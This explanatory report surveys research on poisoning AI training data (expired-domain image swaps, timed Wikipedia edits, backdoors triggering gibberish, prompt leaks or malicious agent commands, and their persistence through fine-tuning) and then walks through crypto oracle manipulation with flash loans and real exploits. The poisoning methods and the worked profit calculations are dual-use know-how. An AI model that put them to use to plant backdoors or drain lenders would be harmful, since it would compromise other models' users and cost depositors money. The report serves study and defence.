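Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an attacker could do this. They found two weaknesses that arise because time passes between one person choosing web content for a dataset and another person using it.

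Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites have since closed and their domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and put different images at the old addresses. Researchers named this attack **split-view poisoning** because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content.

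In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, and $1,000 would have been enough to control at least 0.05 percent. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have been enough to control 0.1 percent of its images, because collecting them had taken almost a year and some of the sites hosting them had already disappeared.

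To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten of them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, so they did not corrupt anyone's data.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose domains whose captions already contain the right words. To make a model classify a certain photo as an apple, an attacker would buy domains with captions about apples and put the photo there. The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the model misclassify the chosen photo in 60 percent of attempts. In a similar test, they got a filter for explicit images to flag a chosen picture more than 90 percent of the time.

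The other weakness affects Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many AI developers train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, known as dumps. In 2022 Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, started a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict, usually to within about half an hour, when the software would reach a given article. In **frontrunning poisoning**, the attacker makes a false edit just before then, and the dump keeps it even if editors remove it an hour later.

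Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5 percent of such edits to English Wikipedia would have ended up in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. They based these figures on past edits and made none themselves. They expected a real attacker to achieve much lower rates because Wikipedia blocks accounts and limits rapid editing. These measures would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who wanted to change only a few articles.

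The researchers searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

Dataset maintainers have since partly fixed this weakness. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, which lets users detect a replacement. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, computed its fingerprints in early 2023 in response to the research and kept them when it released a cleaned-up dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to its PyPI documentation, the most popular download tool, *img2dataset*, can discard images that don't match their fingerprints, but only if the user turns the check on.

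Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish them once a month instead of twice and to add a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new system was meant to provide a guaranteed level of service, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but Carlini and colleagues had instead recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had time to correct it. The widely used file of current articles still comes from the old system.

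Wikipedia makes up only about 0.067 percent of the documents in a modern training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The paper examines how an attacker could reach the rest of the web without buying anything, by posting comments on other people's sites. It found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. An attacker could not post on all of these, since some sites moderate comments or have closed them, but even a fraction would cover a wide range of subjects. The comment must then get through the crawler, the text-extraction software, and the developer's filters.

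### Code, fine-tuning sets, feedback and other models

Anyone can publish code in **public repositories**, such as those on GitHub, and coding models learn from it. Schuster and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) that a few crafted files in the training code could teach a code-completion model to suggest a weak form of encryption. Test runs should remove much of Poison Fountain's output, but they would not catch this attack, because code with weak encryption runs normally.

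**Fine-tuning sets** are small, so each example has more influence, but people can also read a larger share of them. The attacker might be a contractor who writes examples, or a stranger who uploads a useful-looking dataset to Hugging Face. Fine-tuning can also overwrite behaviour that an attacker planted earlier in training. To learn whether planted behaviour survives when nothing reinforces it, the developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, put a very small number of harmless poisoned examples into its pretraining data and left them out of all later stages (*Apertus*, 2025).

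Attackers have already tried to poison models through **user feedback**. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) warned that attackers can poison classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter within a few months, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam".

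User ratings of a chatbot can be poisoned in the same way. An attacker with many accounts could ask questions that contain a trigger and consistently prefer the harmful answer. The model that developers train to predict people's preferences might then learn to score harmful answers highly whenever the trigger appears, and the chatbot trained on those scores would learn to give them. Companies can limit this by giving little weight to ratings from new or suspicious accounts, but they may have little time to spot those accounts. Cursor's training cycle, for example, takes five hours.

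**Text written by other models** can pass poison along. A new model trained on the output of a backdoored one may copy the bad behaviour if the output shows it. A backdoor might not be passed on if its trigger never comes up while the text is being written. Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training, which can remove poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, only some kinds of planted text survived this step.

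Reading training data does not always reveal whether it is safe. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those sequences, and it developed the same preference, even though the numbers contained no reference to owls. This worked only when both models started from the same base model, so an attacker would need to know which one the victim uses.

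### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation of poisoning by a government concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be meant for AI models, because they published enormous amounts of text but had few human visitors and were awkward to use. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

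The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard also reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Alyukov and colleagues disputed the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their smaller test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and about 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers call such gaps data voids and concluded that these voids explained the references better than successful grooming did.

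The two rates are hard to compare because NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was known to have spread, and designed some of its prompts to get the chatbot to write a false story. The explanations also overlap. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, on purpose or not, and a chatbot that finds nothing better may use those articles.

Neither test shows that the network changed any model's parameters. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that they found the articles through live search, as with the hot dog championship.

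Asking the same model the same questions with search turned off would help separate the effects of search and training. If it still repeated a claim, the claim would probably have come from its training data, though not necessarily from the Pravda network, which mostly copies material that Russian outlets have already published. The origin of the poisoned examples in Apertus is known, because its developers wrote them for the experiment.

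The network could still have reached training data, because its pages are public and crawlers can copy them. Filters that remove near-duplicates should delete many of the repeated articles, but they might miss translations. Developers can also block the network's domains once they know them, but that would not stop a commenter from posting the same claims on ordinary websites.

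## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

A leading language model learns from trillions of tokens, so it might seem that an attacker would have to publish an enormous amount of text to affect it. Some researchers now argue that a few hundred documents could be enough. Their argument has four premises:

- An attacker can put a few hundred documents where crawlers will find them.
- The number of documents needed does not grow with the dataset.
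- Enough of the documents get through the developer's filters.
- The planted behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference tuning.

Anyone can publish 250 web pages, so the first premise is easy to accept. There is good evidence that the number needed for a simple backdoor stays roughly constant as models grow, up to 13 billion parameters, but more complicated behaviour has required far more poisoned data. Whether the data gets through the filters, and whether its effect lasts through later training, depends heavily on what the attacker plants.

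### Seventy-two poisoned models

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

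Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a chatbot useless whenever it reads a web page containing the trigger.

To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next:

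PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. With 500, models of all four sizes learned the behaviour at about the same point in their training, although the largest had by then been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

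### Count and percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was:

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model

Poisoning the larger model took about the same number of documents as poisoning the smaller one, but only 1/22 the share of the training data. If the attack had needed a fixed share, 250 documents for the smaller model would have meant about 5,400 for the larger one.

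The difference becomes huge for the largest datasets. Earlier experiments often poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, which would require millions of documents in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens:

| Training data | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 6 million |

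Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. Larger training datasets include more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to publish poisoned documents, while the number needed stays nearly the same.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

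The number of poisoned tokens may also matter more than their share when there is no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, researchers trained models on data that included short texts favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested which company the models preferred. A model with 65 million parameters saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, 0.01 percent of its data, and favoured the attacker's choice 9.5 percentage points more often than a clean model did. A model with 709 million parameters saw about 280,000 poisoned tokens, only 0.001 percent of its data, but the shift was 11.1 points. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in size.

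The share does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data at random and measured Δ, the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a developer adds clean data until the poisoned share is a tenth of what it was, the damage falls by a factor of 10ᵃ.

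In a simple theory, the exponent a would be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε from their best values, and close to those values the loss grows with the square of the distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. A few hundred documents would do almost none of the general damage that the participants in Poison Fountain want.

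### Order, density and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested whether it matters when during training a model sees the poisoned data. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published snapshots from throughout its training. They resumed training from these snapshots on data poisoned with a new backdoor, in which three Latin words made the model switch from English to German.

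A model trains on examples in batches, and its parameters change after each batch. Snapshots from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end all learned the switch after four batches of only poisoned examples. This suggests that the amount of clean text a model has already trained on makes little difference. But the four batches contained about 4,000 examples in total, so the figure of 250 does not apply in every case.

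The researchers then varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and the spacing between those batches. Spacing had little effect on how many poisoned examples a model needed to learn the behaviour, but models needed more when each batch held a higher share of them. The researchers suspect that a model has to adjust its parameters a certain number of times to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned examples each adjustment uses. An attacker's web pages would normally be spread thinly through the training data, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

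Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it.

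They also planted the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor came to work more than 80 percent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the formula that the researchers fitted to these results, the number needed for a success rate s in a dataset of n examples grows roughly as

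log(log n / log(1/s))

This hardly changes as n grows, which is why the paper calls the number "near-constant".

The training settings mattered more. Backdooring GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 poisoned examples when each update to the model's parameters was larger, and 90 when it was smaller. Order also mattered in fine-tuning, since training Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on enough clean ones removed the backdoor almost completely.

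### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Gibberish is a nuisance but isn't very dangerous. Anthropic, which took part in the study, acknowledged that the result might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. The leading companies train on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as the study used for its largest model. The study's largest dataset was about 40 times the size of its smallest, so the pattern would have to hold over another increase of about the same proportion.

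More complex behaviour seems to take more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The poisoned examples were meant to teach it a backdoor that makes hidden tool calls, which are requests that an AI agent sends to other software. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, but it often did from about 1,000 or more.

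These results support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but the number was about ten times what the German switch had required. Adding still more poison could expose the attack, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to make the hidden calls without the trigger, and a developer could notice them.

Planting false medical information is more harmful than planting gibberish. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which Alber and colleagues put false medical claims into a popular training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with about 2,000 false articles, and that the resulting model produced 4.8 percent more harmful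 content. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, called the increase in the risk of medical harm significant.

This attack needs no trigger, so it could affect any patient or doctor who asks about the subject. But its effect was much weaker than that of a successful backdoor, and a 4.8 percent increase does not mean the model became generally unreliable.

We also can't tell from the 0.001 percent figure how many articles it would take to poison a larger model. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 200,000 articles if the effect depends on the share of poisoned data, but 2,000 might still be enough if it depends on the number of articles. Medical claims differ from a made-up trigger because the clean data contains many accurate pages on the same subject, and more of them might weaken the effect of the false ones.

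### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this by inserting comments into saved copies of web pages and running the pages through the software that prepares data for an open language model.

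About 72 percent of the comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Because only 3.4 percent of pages had comments, the chance that a randomly chosen page would get a comment into the dataset was about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

That figure overstates the difficulty of the attack, because most of those pages have no comment section and a program could skip them. An attacker who posted only where comments were possible would need about 6,300 pages. The true number would be higher, since some sites block or delete such comments.

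The filters probably rejected most of the pages with poisoned comments for reasons other than the poison, because pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, 7.2 percent of the time.

But these comments were short, plausible questions and answers, averaging fewer than 40 words. The documents that worked in groups of 250 were much longer and largely random tokens, which should be easier to filter out. When the researchers had a model rephrase planted text, the gibberish disappeared, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. The best evidence that a small, constant number of documents is enough therefore comes from poison that is relatively easy to remove.

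Anthropic argues that getting poisoned data into the dataset has always been the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would use one particular page could make that page longer. The lower document count helps attackers most if they have many chances to publish but cannot tell which pages a developer will keep.

### What later training removes

The fine-tuning and preference tuning that follow pretraining can weaken a backdoor.

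Early results conflicted. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models and found that safety training did not remove them. But they had added the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned and preference-tuned the models on clean data.

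Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

- **Gibberish:** after the trigger, some models still wrote gibberish in response to nearly every prompt. This backdoor survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data, about 1 million tokens, was poisoned.
- **Leaking the prompt:** the trigger made models repeat text that they had received earlier, which could include confidential instructions.
- **False beliefs:** models became more likely to prefer a chosen product or to get a chosen fact wrong, without any trigger.
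- **Obeying harmful requests:** safety training removed this backdoor. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent increase in harmful ones.

One explanation is that safety training mainly removes behaviour that it directly contradicts. It includes many examples of a model refusing harmful requests, but few that teach a model to ignore a strange trigger that makes it produce gibberish. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference tuning also deactivated a backdoor that had made models obey harmful requests more than 90 percent of the time.

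Souly and colleagues removed most of their German backdoor in a similar way, by training models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and with Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely.

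In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in an ordinary request from someone at Anthropic, so the attacker would not have to insert the trigger.

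With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command about half the time when a prompt contained this trigger. Over 32 attempts per prompt, it produced the command at least once for 92.7 percent of these prompts. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and further training on command-line tasks left the backdoor almost intact. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

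The wording of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. The successful ones stated the link between trigger and command as fact, for example in what looked like routine technical notes. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the rate for the same model was only 3.2 percent.

This experiment supports the claim that a dangerous backdoor can survive later training, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant one. The 0.1 percent share amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 250, the attack failed in every model tested. With 2,500, the fully trained agents produced the command for at most 1.7 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these smaller amounts, and results at larger amounts varied widely between training runs, so the minimum is uncertain.

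The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models retain poisoned behavior better. In the agent experiments, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 600 million parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. But in the experiments with rival companies in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the planted preference after clean fine-tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. A mild preference between two aircraft makers may be easier to overwrite than a rule that links a file path to a command.

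## Manipulating the market price that an oracle reads

The cost of manipulating a market price depends on how far the price has to move and how long it has to stay there, whereas the cost of data poisoning depends mainly on how many poisoned documents a model has to learn from. Moving a price and holding it there can be cheap when few people trade the asset. As in the Mango Markets case, the attacker's trades are real and the oracle reports their price accurately.

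### A pool with a million tokens

Many tokens trade in liquidity pools. A pool is a smart contract that holds two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. In the most widely used design, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, describe, the amounts of the two assets must always multiply to the same number:

x · y = k

Here x is the number of tokens in the pool and y is the number of dollars. The price of a token is y/x, so it rises when people add dollars to the pool and take out tokens. Real pools charge a small fee, which the following example leaves out.

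Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so the price is $1. An attacker pays in another $1,000,000. The pool now has $2,000,000. To keep the product of the two amounts the same, it can hold only 500,000 tokens, so it gives the attacker the other 500,000. The new price is $2,000,000 / 500,000 = $4.

A lending protocol whose oracle reads this pool now values the attacker's 500,000 tokens at $2,000,000. If it lends 75 percent of the collateral's value, it pays out $1,500,000. The attacker never repays the loan, gives up the tokens, and makes a profit of $500,000.

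The lender loses twice what the attacker gains. Other traders see the pool paying up to $4 for a token worth $1, and they sell to it until the price is back to $1. The lender is left with tokens worth $500,000 against a loan of $1,500,000, a loss of $1,000,000. Half of that loss has gone to the attacker and half to the traders who sold at the inflated price.

A small push would not have worked. If the pool starts with D dollars and the attacker spends s, the price rises by a factor of (1 + s/D)², and the attacker's profit is

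s · [0.75 · (1 + s/D) − 1]

This is negative until s exceeds a third of D, because the attacker pays more for each successive token and gets back only 75 percent of the tokens' reported value.

| Attacker spends | Tokens received | New price | Loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 200,000 | $1.56 | $234,375 | −$15,625 |
| $500,000 | 333,333 | $2.25 | $562,500 | $62,500 |
| $1,000,000 | 500,000 | $4.00 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
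| $2,000,000 | 666,667 | $9.00 | $4,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Beyond that point the profit grows faster than the spending, until the lender runs out of deposits. The lender's risk therefore depends on how large its deposits are relative to the pool. A protocol with $50,000 to lend would face little risk from manipulation of this pool, while one with $5,000,000 would be an obvious target.

### What a flash loan adds

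The attacker in this example needed $1,000,000, but could borrow it with a flash loan. The lender doesn't need collateral because if the borrower doesn't repay the loan in the same transaction, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

With a flash loan of $1,000,000, the attacker buys the tokens, borrows $1,500,000 against them, repays the flash loan and keeps $500,000. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, points out that the only cost is the transaction fee. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run on smart contracts.

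Flash loans also remove most of the risk. If the lending protocol has too little money, the transaction fails and the attacker loses only the transaction fee. Nobody else can trade while the transaction runs, so an attacker who already owns 500,000 tokens can buy more to raise the price, borrow $1,500,000 against the original tokens, and sell the new ones back to the pool for the full $1,000,000. The attacker has given up tokens worth $500,000 for a loan of $1,500,000, so the profit is $1,000,000, the lender's entire loss.

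Attackers were using the method by February 2020. Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) analyses two attacks from that month that returned more than 500,000 percent on the attackers' own money. With better-chosen amounts, one of the attacks could have made $829,500 instead of $350,000.

In the inequality p·G > C + q·F, a flash loan brings C, the cost of the attack, close to zero. But the loan lasts for only one transaction, so it helps only against a lender that uses the price at that moment.

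### Averaging the price over time

A time-weighted average price makes a brief jump count for little. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so 30 minutes contain 150 blocks. If the price is $4 for one of them and $1 for the rest, the average is

(149 × $1 + 1 × $4) / 150 = $1.02

The lender now values the 500,000 tokens at $510,000 and lends $382,500. An attacker who spent $1,000,000 to buy them and then abandoned them would lose $617,500. If the $1,000,000 came from a flash loan, the attacker could not repay it and the transaction would fail.

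To break even, the attacker would have to keep the price at $4 for 84 blocks, or about 17 minutes. During that time other traders would sell tokens to the pool, and the attacker would have to keep buying them at several times their worth.

A rich attacker might still get around this protection by holding the price up for long enough, especially if few other people own the token and could sell it. An attacker can also raise the average with a single block by pushing the price much higher, which is cheaper in a small pool. If a pool holds $10,000 and 10,000 tokens, spending $190,000 on tokens raises the price from $1 to $400. One block at $400 lifts the 150-block average to $3.66, and an attacker who bought tokens earlier could exploit that.

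An average also lags behind real changes in price. Suppose the token in the original example really falls from $1 to 50 cents. Ten minutes later, the 30-minute average is still 83 cents, and the protocol lends 62.5 cents per token. Anyone can then buy tokens for 50 cents, borrow 62.5 cents against each and never repay the loan. A longer window protects better against manipulation but makes this lag worse.

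### An average of one trade: YieldBlox

Some oracles weight prices by volume instead of time. If the trades in a window have prices pᵢ and sizes vᵢ, the volume-weighted average is Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ vᵢ. Large trades count for more, so a manipulator normally has to trade a lot to move the average. But if the window contains only one trade, the average is that trade's price, however small the trade.

This happened to YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain, in February 2026. According to the security company Halborn, the pool accepted a token called USTRY, worth about $1.05, as collateral. The pool's oracle, Reflector, used a volume-weighted average of USTRY's price on Stellar. The only market maker (a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell) had withdrawn, and nobody had traded USTRY there for 15 minutes.

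The attacker offered USTRY for sale at a hugely inflated price, then used a second account to buy 0.05 USTRY at about $106.70 per token. This trade, worth about $5, dominated the window and raised the reported price a hundredfold. The attacker then borrowed everything the pool had, about $10.2 million, against USTRY that was worth far less.

If others had traded 1,000 USTRY at $1.05 in the same window, the attacker's purchase would have moved the average by about half a cent. The formula was sound, but the market had too little trading to produce a reliable price. Halborn says the oracle worked as designed and recommends that lenders require a minimum amount of trading before they rely on a price.

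The operators of Stellar's main validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, froze $7.2 million in the attacker's accounts. YieldBlox offered a 10 percent bounty for returning the money, but the attacker let the 72-hour deadline pass.

### A pool built for the purpose: Nostra

The YieldBlox attacker found an empty market, but in September 2026 somebody created a new market to attack Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), an article on a website that covers crypto thefts, reconstructs the attack from the company's statement and several security researchers' work.

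Nostra accepted its own token, NSTR, as collateral. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000. The attacker, who had been collecting NSTR since March, created a new pool to trade it for a form of Bitcoin and put in about 1.5 bitcoins' worth. A small purchase then moved the pool's price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

GeckoTerminal, a service that tracks prices in such pools, appears to have started using the new pool as a source for NSTR's price. That price apparently then reached Pragma, the oracle Nostra used, which combined it with an accurate price from another source. The accurate price did little to correct the error, because the midpoint between a fraction of a cent and $99 is about $50, which is still thousands of times too high.

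One account borrowed about $3.5 million, a figure that Nostra confirmed. The attacker did not need a flash loan. An independent researcher calculated that the collateral was worth about $421 and that the oracle had overstated the price by a factor of 8,306.

A limit on total borrowing against NSTR would have helped regardless of the price the oracle reported, because a token worth $550,000 in total could not have backed a $3.5 million loan. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. In March 2025, Nostra had already stopped borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and had admitted that it had no backup price source.

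The same kind of attack hit two other protocols within weeks. In August 2026, somebody manipulated the price of the MAMO token and took roughly $9 million from the lending protocol Moonwell, according to Whale Alert's *Moonwell DeFi lending protocol exploited for about $9 million* (2026). In September, Rekt reported a theft from Tectonic, a protocol on the Cronos blockchain, in which an attacker raised the price of the TONIC token about 300-fold and borrowed $120.4 million.

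Cronos recovered $111.2 million of this by rolling back 10,961 blocks, which erased the transactions in them. Such exceptions are rare, and normally nobody can undo a confirmed transaction. A rollback also erases the transactions of people who had nothing to do with the theft, and it can't recover money already moved to another blockchain, which in this case was $9.19 million.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

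All these tokens had small markets. Bitcoin's market is much larger, but *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs that traders were moving Bitcoin's price for a few seconds at a time to win bets on Polymarket.

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. At first, a Chainlink oracle supplied one price for the start and one for the end. Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges by taking volume-weighted averages and then medians. An attacker who moves the price on the largest exchange can still move the combined price, because traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges closely aligned.

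The bets were small compared with the Bitcoin market. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. But in half of all windows, Bitcoin ended within 0.066 percent of its starting price, so a manipulator could change which bets won by moving the price slightly in the last few seconds.

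To look for such pushes, Dai and colleagues divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second intervals. For each interval, they calculated the net order flow on Binance, which is the dollar value of buy orders minus that of sell orders. They then compared 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contracts, with the first 56 days of the five-minute contract.

Before the launch, the last ten seconds of each five-minute window looked like the rest. After it, net order flow in those seconds rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the window, and the size of price movements rose by 15 percent. In the 6 percent of windows that were still close, with the contract costing between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, the rise in order flow was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

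In the ten seconds after a window closed, the price also tended to reverse about a tenth of its movement in the previous ten seconds, or about a quarter in close contests. There was no such reversal before the launch. If traders had been reacting to news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed at its new level.

Market makers behaved as though they knew about the manipulation. As close contests neared their end, the amount of Bitcoin on offer near the current price rose by about 19 percent on Binance, while the equivalent figure for contracts on Polymarket fell by about 64 percent. Market makers mainly fear customers who know more about the asset than they do. A manipulator has no special knowledge of Bitcoin, so trading with one on Binance is fairly safe, but a market maker who sells a manipulator the contract on Polymarket is left holding the side that is about to lose.

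#### Who won and who lost

Dai and colleagues then tried to identify the manipulated windows. They gave each one a score:

push intensity = |net flow in the last 10 seconds| / median |net flow| in the 10-second intervals of the first 250 seconds

They labelled the top tenth of windows, the 1,613 that scored at least 16.11, as manipulated. A disproportionate share of these fell during Asian trading hours and at weekends, when fewer people trade and the same amount of money moves the price further.

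In these windows, late trades often overturned the expected result. When Polymarket gave one side at least a 90 percent chance but the late flow on Binance went the other way, the favourite lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. This shows that a large late trade can decide the bet, but not why somebody made it, because a big order moves the price whatever its purpose. When one side was this heavily favoured, 304 of the pushes went against it and 300 went with it. A manipulator gains almost nothing by helping a side that is already 99 percent certain to win, so at least some of these trades probably had nothing to do with Polymarket.

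Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of each wallet, or account, before fees. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in other windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
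| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

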